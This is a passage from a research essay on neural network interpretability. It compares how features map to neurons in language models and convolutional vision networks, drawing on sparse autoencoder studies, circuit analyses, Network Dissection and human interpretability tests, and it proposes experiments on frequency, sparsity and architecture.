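The third row looks like a problem for the capacity argument, because these features became less concentrated when more neurons were available. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that broad features may split. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting online. No single neuron would then match "all capitals", even if each new neuron were clean.

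Splitting makes the theories harder to test. If a feature has its own neuron in a small model but not in a large one, the large model either represents it with shared neurons or has split it among several clean ones. Researchers can check which by comparing when the neurons fire. Neurons that jointly represent the feature should fire on the same examples, while neurons that split it should mostly fire on different ones.

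Larger models also seem to gain clean neurons for more specialised features. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* found a shift towards code and mathematics in larger Pythia models, but only in neurons with a match in another model family.

This fits the idea that larger models give neurons to features further down the order of importance. It doesn't show that the new features are rarer, because a feature that occurs throughout code could be more frequent than many features of ordinary prose.

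### Most features have no matching neuron

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) started with features and looked for matching neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. For a random sample of the roughly one million features in the smallest autoencoder, they calculated the correlation between each feature's activation and that of every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the sampled features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

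The finding is strong evidence that most features don't have their own neuron, but weaker evidence about how many neurons are clean. Llama 3.1 8B has about 229,000 neurons in the first half of its layers. If a model of that size had a million features at its midpoint, at most about 23% of them could have their own neuron, even if every neuron were clean. Anthropic hasn't published the number of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, so we can't do this calculation for it.

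Templeton and colleagues also examined 50 random neurons by hand. These typically responded to several unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret than the autoencoder's features. This is more direct evidence that clean neurons are a minority, but a sample of 50 is too small to estimate their share precisely.

### Yet small groups of neurons control some tasks

By contrast, Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, which were about as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. When they instead used the coordinates of each MLP layer's output, which is a weighted sum of its neurons, the circuits were about 100 times larger, so the small size depended on using the neuron axes.

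They also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. The researchers found 257 neurons with a large estimated influence on the answer. They picked 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

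In one case, researchers could change a model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions by scaling the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron between zero and twice its normal value. Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron with such a large effect on their tasks in GPT-2 XL, so how much one neuron can control seems to depend on the model, the task and how researchers choose the neuron.

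These results are compatible with those of Templeton and colleagues because a neuron can be unambiguous within one task and still be polysemantic across all text. If a neuron adds up ten independent features, all equally common and equally strong, its correlation with any one of them is 1/√10, or 0.32, which is close to the limit that most features in Claude 3 Sonnet fell below. But if only one of the ten features occurs in a task, the correlation within that task is 1.

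One neuron in the agreement circuit, for example, activates negatively on plural subjects in English. Its positive activations are less clean, but seem to occur on Spanish and Portuguese verb forms that mean "can". The test sentences were all in English, so the positive activations were irrelevant to the task.

The two studies also address different questions. Templeton and colleagues looked for a single neuron that matched each feature, while a circuit can use several neurons for the same feature. None of the three neurons for "social security" matches the phrase well, so they would fail the single-neuron test, but they could still work well together in a small circuit.

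Some neurons in the Texas circuit aren't specific to its topic either. One that helps the model say "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'".

### Testing the effect of frequency

No published study appears to have changed how often a feature occurs in a language model's training text and then checked whether the feature gained or lost its own neuron. Gao and colleagues changed a training condition by setting most weights to zero, but they didn't vary how often features occurred.

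The closest evidence may come from the autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues. Each unit in an autoencoder's hidden layer has its own ReLU, so it is a kind of neuron. The researchers checked whether the autoencoders had a unit for each of several hundred chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts were much more likely to have one. In the largest autoencoder, which had about 12 million units in use, a concept had an even chance of having its own unit if it made up slightly less than one in 12 million tokens. In the smaller autoencoders, the frequency needed for an even chance was higher, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of units in use.

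This is what we would expect if frequent concepts get units first when there aren't enough for every concept. But the researchers observed the frequencies without changing them, and frequent concepts may also be more important. The autoencoders and Claude 3 Sonnet were trained on similar text, so the effect could come from training either one. An autoencoder's training also explicitly favors having few units active at once, while an ordinary language model's does not.

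Clean neurons can form without unequal frequencies. The specialised neurons that Abedsoltan and colleagues found formed when all the clusters were equally common, even when the directions for different clusters overlapped. But those networks had plenty of neurons for each cluster, and frequency should matter most when neurons are scarce. Repeating the experiment with clusters of unequal frequency and far fewer neurons would be an easy first test.

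A fuller test would be to train small language models on English text mixed with some text in another language. Researchers could separately vary the amount of text in the other language and how much each of its tokens counts in the loss, which would distinguish the effect of frequency from that of importance.

| Version | Share of tokens | Weight of each token in the loss | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
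| Standard | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| Rare | 0.25% | 4 | 1% |
| Frequent | 4% | 0.25 | 1% |
| Less important | 1% | 0.25 | 0.25% |

Each version would need several random seeds, and the researchers should repeat the experiment with different languages in case some are easier to detect. They should also train until the loss on the added language levels off, because rare features take longer to learn. They could then measure the precision and recall of the best single neuron on a large sample of the whole training mixture, where any rare second meanings of that neuron are more likely to show up.

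If only importance matters, the first three versions should produce a dedicated neuron about equally often, and the fourth less often. If frequency has its own effect, the frequent version should produce a dedicated neuron more often than the rare version. Going by the storage formulas, frequency might have such an effect, because a frequent feature collides more often with any feature that shares its neuron, and those collisions also cause errors in the other feature.

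## Why do convolutional vision networks have more interpretable neurons than language models?

Some of the best-documented dedicated neurons are in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a vision network from 2014 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Elhage and colleagues contrast its early layers, where many neurons correspond to recognisable features, with large language models, where such neurons seem rare. If the contrast is real, a theory of dedicated neurons should explain it.

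### What counts as a neuron in a convolutional network

A convolutional network represents an image as a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position. Each number in the list belongs to a different channel. To compute a channel, the network slides a small window of weights over the previous layer and calculates

*a*(*i*, *j*) = ReLU(*b* + Σ *w*(*c*, *u*, *v*) · *x*(*c*, *i* + *u*, *j* + *v*))

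Here *x*(*c*, *i*, *j*) is the value of input channel *c* at row *i* and column *j*, and *b* is the bias. The sum runs over all input channels and all offsets (*u*, *v*) in the window.

Suppose the input is a greyscale image and the window is 3 × 3, with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. If the left column of a patch is black (0) and the right column is white (1), the weighted sum is 3. If the patch is a uniform colour, the sum is 0. This channel therefore detects vertical edges that are dark on the left.

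A convolutional channel uses the same weights at every position, so researchers treat the whole channel as one neuron, or "unit", with one activation per position. The ReLU acts on each channel separately, which gives the layer a privileged basis.

### Curves, cats and cars

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of units in an early layer of InceptionV1 (mixed3b) that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. The evidence that they detect curves is much stronger than a list of the images that activate each unit most. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one unit, that unit gradually stopped firing and the next one in the family started. They could also trace through the weights how the network computes the curves, and they built similar detectors by setting weights by hand.

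In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined one of these units, number 379, across its whole activation range. It fires in 11% of cases, usually weakly. One of them sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. By this sorting, curves and imperfect curves accounted for about 55% of the unit's total activation.

When the researchers traced which parts of the images in the other 45% had excited the unit, they found that many of these images contained faint curves that the hand labels had missed. They conclude that any secondary function would have to be rare.

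InceptionV1 has mixed units too. Unit 55 in a later layer, mixed4e, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. A unit in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, leaving no pure car unit.

The car feature has its own neuron in mixed4c but not in the next layer, although cars are just as common in the images. This is possibly because mixed4c has to combine wheels and windows, which may require a nonlinear gate, while the next layer only has to pass the result on. That would fit the gate explanation better than most of the evidence from language models does, but it is a single example.

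### Comparing units with labelled images

To survey whole layers, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, collected images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They scored each unit in three steps:

1. They found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and marked the regions above it.
2. For each concept, they divided the area where these regions overlap the concept by the total area that either one covers.
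3. If the result was above 0.04, they counted the unit as a detector for that concept. If several concepts passed, they kept the best.

The threshold is lenient. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, a unit can pass when only 42% of the region it marks contains that concept, so a unit that counts as a detector can still be polysemantic.

The method is more informative for comparing sets of axes. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, and randomly rotated their activations. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though a later layer could have undone the rotation exactly. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work, concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than we would expect from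 arbitrary axes.

This contradicts a 2013 result by Szegedy and colleagues, cited in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, that vision neurons were no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. The 2013 comparison relied on inspecting top examples, a method that also made random directions in BERT look meaningful. Comparing them using pixel labels is better.

Bau and colleagues also had raters check descriptions that earlier annotators had written for AlexNet's units. For each unit, the raters saw 15 strongly activating images and decided whether the description fitted most of the highlighted patches.

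| Layer | Units that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 59% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 49% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 64% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 67% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 76% |

Overall, 64% of the units passed. The closest figure for language models is probably from the *Softmax Linear Units* study, where evaluators found about 35% of neurons in standard transformers interpretable. Their task was harder because they had to find a rule themselves and the standard was stricter. The real gap on top examples may therefore be smaller than a factor of two, and neither test measures how many neurons are each dedicated to a single feature.

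### Newer vision models are no easier to interpret

If vision networks generally had interpretable units, we might expect the units in larger networks to be even easier to interpret, because those networks have more of them. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this on 767 units from nine models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it more.

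Participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet. Two of the most recent designs did worse: ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and the vision transformer (ViT), which splits an image into patches and processes them like tokens. Most differences between models were not statistically significant.

The two new images also came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation range. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy fell sharply. A polysemantic unit could score well with the most extreme images, because if its examples showed both cats and cars, a participant could choose the image that contained either.

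*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel) replaced the human participants with a measure of image similarity and scored over 70 million units in 835 models. The automated scores correlated at 0.80 with the human ones. Of the nine original models, GoogLeNet scored highest, and ConvNeXt and the two vision transformers scored lowest. Across all the models, those with higher classification accuracy tended to have less interpretable units. Even GoogLeNet had some very unclear units. Its 42 lowest-scoring untested units averaged 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

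But the small differences in the human study may not mean much. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test on two of the models after replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range. This should have forced participants to guess, but they could still use the weakly activating examples to rule out an answer.

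| | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/32 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative examples | 60% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the possible improvement | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues point out that the ranking reverses if we subtract the baseline. If we instead divide by the room left for improvement, the two models are practically equal. So the test doesn't show that convolutional units are easier to interpret than those of a vision transformer.

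### Curve features without a neuron

Cammarata and colleagues noticed that even the curve units leave gaps in the range of orientations they cover. Units that respond to curves at two very different orientations seem to help fill these gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same early layers and found curve features at some of the orientations to which no single unit responded. One double-curve unit broke down mainly into two ordinary curve features and a double-curve feature. As Gorton increased the autoencoder's penalty on activations, the double-curve feature grew weaker and the two ordinary ones grew stronger, which suggests that the unit represents two features in superposition rather than one unusual shape.

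Other units also split. One that responded to boundaries with fur on one side became a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. Gorton gives these as examples and doesn't estimate how common they are. Because orientation is continuous, the number of "missing" curve features depends partly on how finely the autoencoder divides it.

The early layers of InceptionV1 may have more clean neurons than a language model, but they also have superposition. In an appendix, Gorton also reports that many features are spread across InceptionV1's parallel branches, which are groups of channels with different window sizes. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples of features spread across layers. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) finds evidence consistent with superposition in image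 models and in the visual cortex.

### Are visual features less sparse?

A difference in sparsity is the explanation that follows most directly from the toy models. Curve units fire at about 10% of positions. By contrast, Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people whose names probably come up less than once in a million tokens.

In the two-feature formulas, if two equally important features share a dimension, the expected error is *p*/2 of their combined squared strength, where *p* is how often each is active.

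| Each feature is active on | Share of the squared strength lost by sharing |
|---|---|
| 10% of inputs | 5% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% |
| One in a million | 0.00005% |

Consistent with this, the absolute-value networks had mostly clean neurons when features were active on 10% of inputs and none when features were active on 0.1%.

But the 10% figure includes all of a curve unit's activations, most of which are weak, and clear curves at any one orientation are much rarer. Even if they appeared at only 0.5% of positions, sharing a neuron would do 5,000 times as much harm to a curve feature, relative to its strength, as to a one-in-a-million feature.

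If sparsity were the main cause, early layers should have cleaner units than late ones, since edges and curves are more common than particular objects. The AlexNet ratings show roughly the opposite, with the highest share of interpretable units in the last layer. In the human study by Zimmermann and colleagues, a layer's depth was only weakly related to its units' scores in most models. Both results are based on images that strongly activate the units, so early units could still be cleaner over their whole range of activation.

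The same study found that units with sparser activations were no easier to interpret. That isn't strong evidence against the sparsity explanation, because a unit's firing rate combines the frequencies of all its features.

### Does using a channel at every position make it more important?

A convolutional network applies each channel across the whole image, so even a feature that is rare at any one position can occur somewhere in most images. The table shows this for a 28 × 28 layer (784 positions), assuming that features occur independently of each other and of position. "Collision" means two equally frequent features are active at the same position.

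| Positions where a feature is active | Images that contain it | Images with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.96% | 7.5% |
| 0.5% | 98% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 54% | 0.08% |
| 0.01% | 7.5% | 0.0008% |

Real curves cluster along the edges of objects, so fewer images would contain a curve than the table suggests. Still, a feature that is active at 0.5% of positions could affect the classification of most images, which makes it important.

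Being useful at many positions doesn't mean that a feature should get its own neuron. Suppose that representing a curve lowers the loss by 0.002 per position on average, while interference with another feature raises it by 0.0001. If these effects add up over the grid's 784 positions, the benefit is 1.57 and the damage is 0.078, so the benefit is still 20 times the damage. Interference depends on which features are active together at one position, and using the channel at more positions doesn't change that.

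Reusing a channel across positions could even increase competition among features. Weight decay penalises the channel's weights only once, however many positions use them, so more features become worth representing.

The argument also can't explain the contrast with language models, because a transformer applies each MLP neuron at every token. It computes each neuron 784 times on a 784-token passage, as many times as a convolutional network computes each channel on a 28 × 28 grid.

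Convolution probably helps more by reducing the number of features. It shares weights across positions, so one channel can detect a curve anywhere in the image, whereas a network without shared weights would need separate neurons for the same curve in different positions. But transformers also share their MLP weights across positions, so this only distinguishes convolutional networks from older designs that don't share weights.

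One difference might come from pooling, which combines a channel's values from several positions. GoogLeNet averages each channel over the whole 7 × 7 grid just before classification, so features from different parts of an image can interfere there even if they never occur at the same position. Two independent features that are each active at 1% of positions would both appear in about 15% of images, but would share a position in only about 0.5%. This favors representing features separately in the final layers, but it doesn't explain the clean curve units in the early layers.

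### Fewer features per neuron

A vision network may have less to represent than a language model. GoogLeNet has about 7,000 units and 1,000 output categories, or seven units per category. GPT2-small has 36,864 neurons and about 50,000 possible output tokens, or 0.7 neurons per token. The comparison is crude, because neither network's features correspond one to one with its outputs, but it suggests more competition for neurons in the language model.

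Bau and colleagues tested the effect of width by increasing AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, after removing the fully connected layers that normally follow it. The new network had detectors for many more concepts and almost the same accuracy. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. The task may not need more visual concepts, AlexNet may be unable to separate more, or the list of labels may have been too short to reveal new ones.

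The first increase supports the idea that features compete for units. But a wider layer has more chances to match a label, so the count of concepts doesn't show whether each unit became cleaner.

Even when the architecture stays the same, the training data and task help determine which features get dedicated units. AlexNet had more detectors when trained on scenes than when trained on objects, possibly because recognising a scene involves identifying several objects. A version trained to add colour to black-and-white images had almost no colour detectors, because its inputs contained no colour.

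Competition might also explain why more accurate vision models tend to have less interpretable units. To separate more categories or handle harder images, a model may need more features than its extra units can accommodate. The automated study by Zimmermann and colleagues can't test this because nobody knows how many features each model has.

### The missing residual stream

InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so each layer gets its input only from the units before it. In a transformer, MLP neurons read from a residual stream that many features share, so interference between those features could make a neuron's input noisier. Early vision layers don't have this source of noise.

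But without a residual stream, InceptionV1's units also have to carry more features. The next layer's units have to pass on the car feature if later layers are going to use it. A transformer can leave a feature in the stream and use its MLP neurons for something else. By this argument, InceptionV1 should have more shared neurons than a transformer, such as the dog units that also carry cars.

Comparisons between vision models don't settle whether residual connections affect how interpretable neurons are. Bau and colleagues found detectors for more concepts in ResNet-152, which has residual connections, than in GoogLeNet. But ResNet-152 is also much deeper and has more units in its last layer. In tests with human raters, ResNet-50 was no more interpretable than GoogLeNet. Comparing otherwise similar networks with and without residual connections would be a better test.

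### ReLU and normalisation

InceptionV1 uses ReLU, while ConvNeXt and vision transformers normally use GELU. Of the original nine models, those with GELU had the lowest automated scores, but they also differ from the others in normalisation, training and many other details.

ReLU alone clearly doesn't make neurons clean. The small language model with a neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text also used ReLU, and in Abedsoltan and colleagues' experiments on clustered data, ReLU didn't clearly produce cleaner neurons than GELU.

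The evidence is more direct for batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using its average and spread over a batch of training examples. Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet with and without it. The two versions had similar accuracies, at 50.5% and 50.0%, but the one with batch normalisation had far fewer detectors. InceptionV1 was designed before batch normalisation existed, which may partly explain why its units are so clear.

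Three copies of AlexNet retrained from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors, so the drop in detectors with batch normalisation is unlikely to be due to chance. Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its features away from the neuron axes during training. This is only a partial explanation, because the ReLU still gives the layer a privileged basis.

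### Are images just easier to judge?

People can compare nine images at a glance, but nine text excerpts take longer to read and may share a grammatical pattern that is hard to notice. Researchers can also gradually adjust an image's pixels to find what excites a unit most, which is harder to do with text because it consists of separate tokens. We should therefore expect people to interpret a larger share of vision units even if the neurons in both kinds of network were equally clean.

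This can't explain the effect of rotating AlexNet's units, because Bau and colleagues used the same images and labels before and after the rotation, so the alignment with single units is real. The experiments with word pairs and small circuits showed that language models' representations also align with their neuron axes, but those effects were measured on different scales, so we can't tell which kind of network has the stronger alignment.

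Images can also give people too much confidence in their interpretation of a feature. Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe features that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision transformers, and to click where each feature would be active in a new image. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, but those features had the lowest score on the clicking task (71, compared with 86 for the best model).

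In that study, models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions tended to have more interpretable features (a rank correlation of 0.91 across the six models). Language features have no equivalent of a visible region, such as the one covering a dog's ear. But when Zimmermann and colleagues compared individual units, they found no reliable link between concentrated activation and interpretability. The two studies used different units and tasks, and the correlation is based on only six models, so it is unclear how much a visible location helps interpretability.

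### Separating the architecture from the data

InceptionV1 and GPT-2 differ in both architecture and data, so comparing them can't show which one matters. Vision transformers help separate the two because they combine image data with an architecture like that of a language model.

| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | InceptionV1, AlexNet, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt | No comparable survey of neurons |
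| Transformer | ViT | Pythia, GPT-2, Llama |

ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 had similar scores once we allowed for their baselines, and ConvNeXt scored low. Both results suggest that convolution alone doesn't make units much easier to interpret. If vision transformers do have more interpretable neurons than language transformers, the data or the task is the most likely reason, but nobody seems to have measured both with the same test.

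More data alone doesn't seem to have a large effect on interpretability. Zimmermann and colleagues compared ResNet-50 and ViT models trained on about a million images to versions pretrained on 400 million captioned images. Average interpretability scores were similar, but in the versions trained on more data, later layers were more interpretable than earlier ones. Using captions also changed the training task, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the task from the effect of more data.

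It may now be possible to test neurons in vision and language models the same way. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts the GPT-4 method of explaining and scoring neurons to images. One model captions each patch of an image, and a language model uses the captions to explain a feature and predict its activations. The paper applies this method to sparse autoencoder features, but it should also work for ordinary channels.

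The resulting scores would still be hard to compare with GPT-2 XL's average of 0.15. Captions leave out details such as the exact angle of a curve, so a clean curve unit could score low. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that their score didn't correlate with the other interpretability measures they tried, so the ranking of two models could depend on the measure used.

A better comparison would train the same small transformer on images and on text, with the same number of MLP neurons and the same activation function. Researchers could vary the number of image categories and the range of topics in the text to see how the number of features affects how interpretable the neurons are. Training convolutional networks on both kinds of data would measure the effect of architecture. For each model, researchers should sample activations across the whole range and compare the neurons with randomly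 rotated axes, so that the result doesn't depend only on whether people find images easier to describe.
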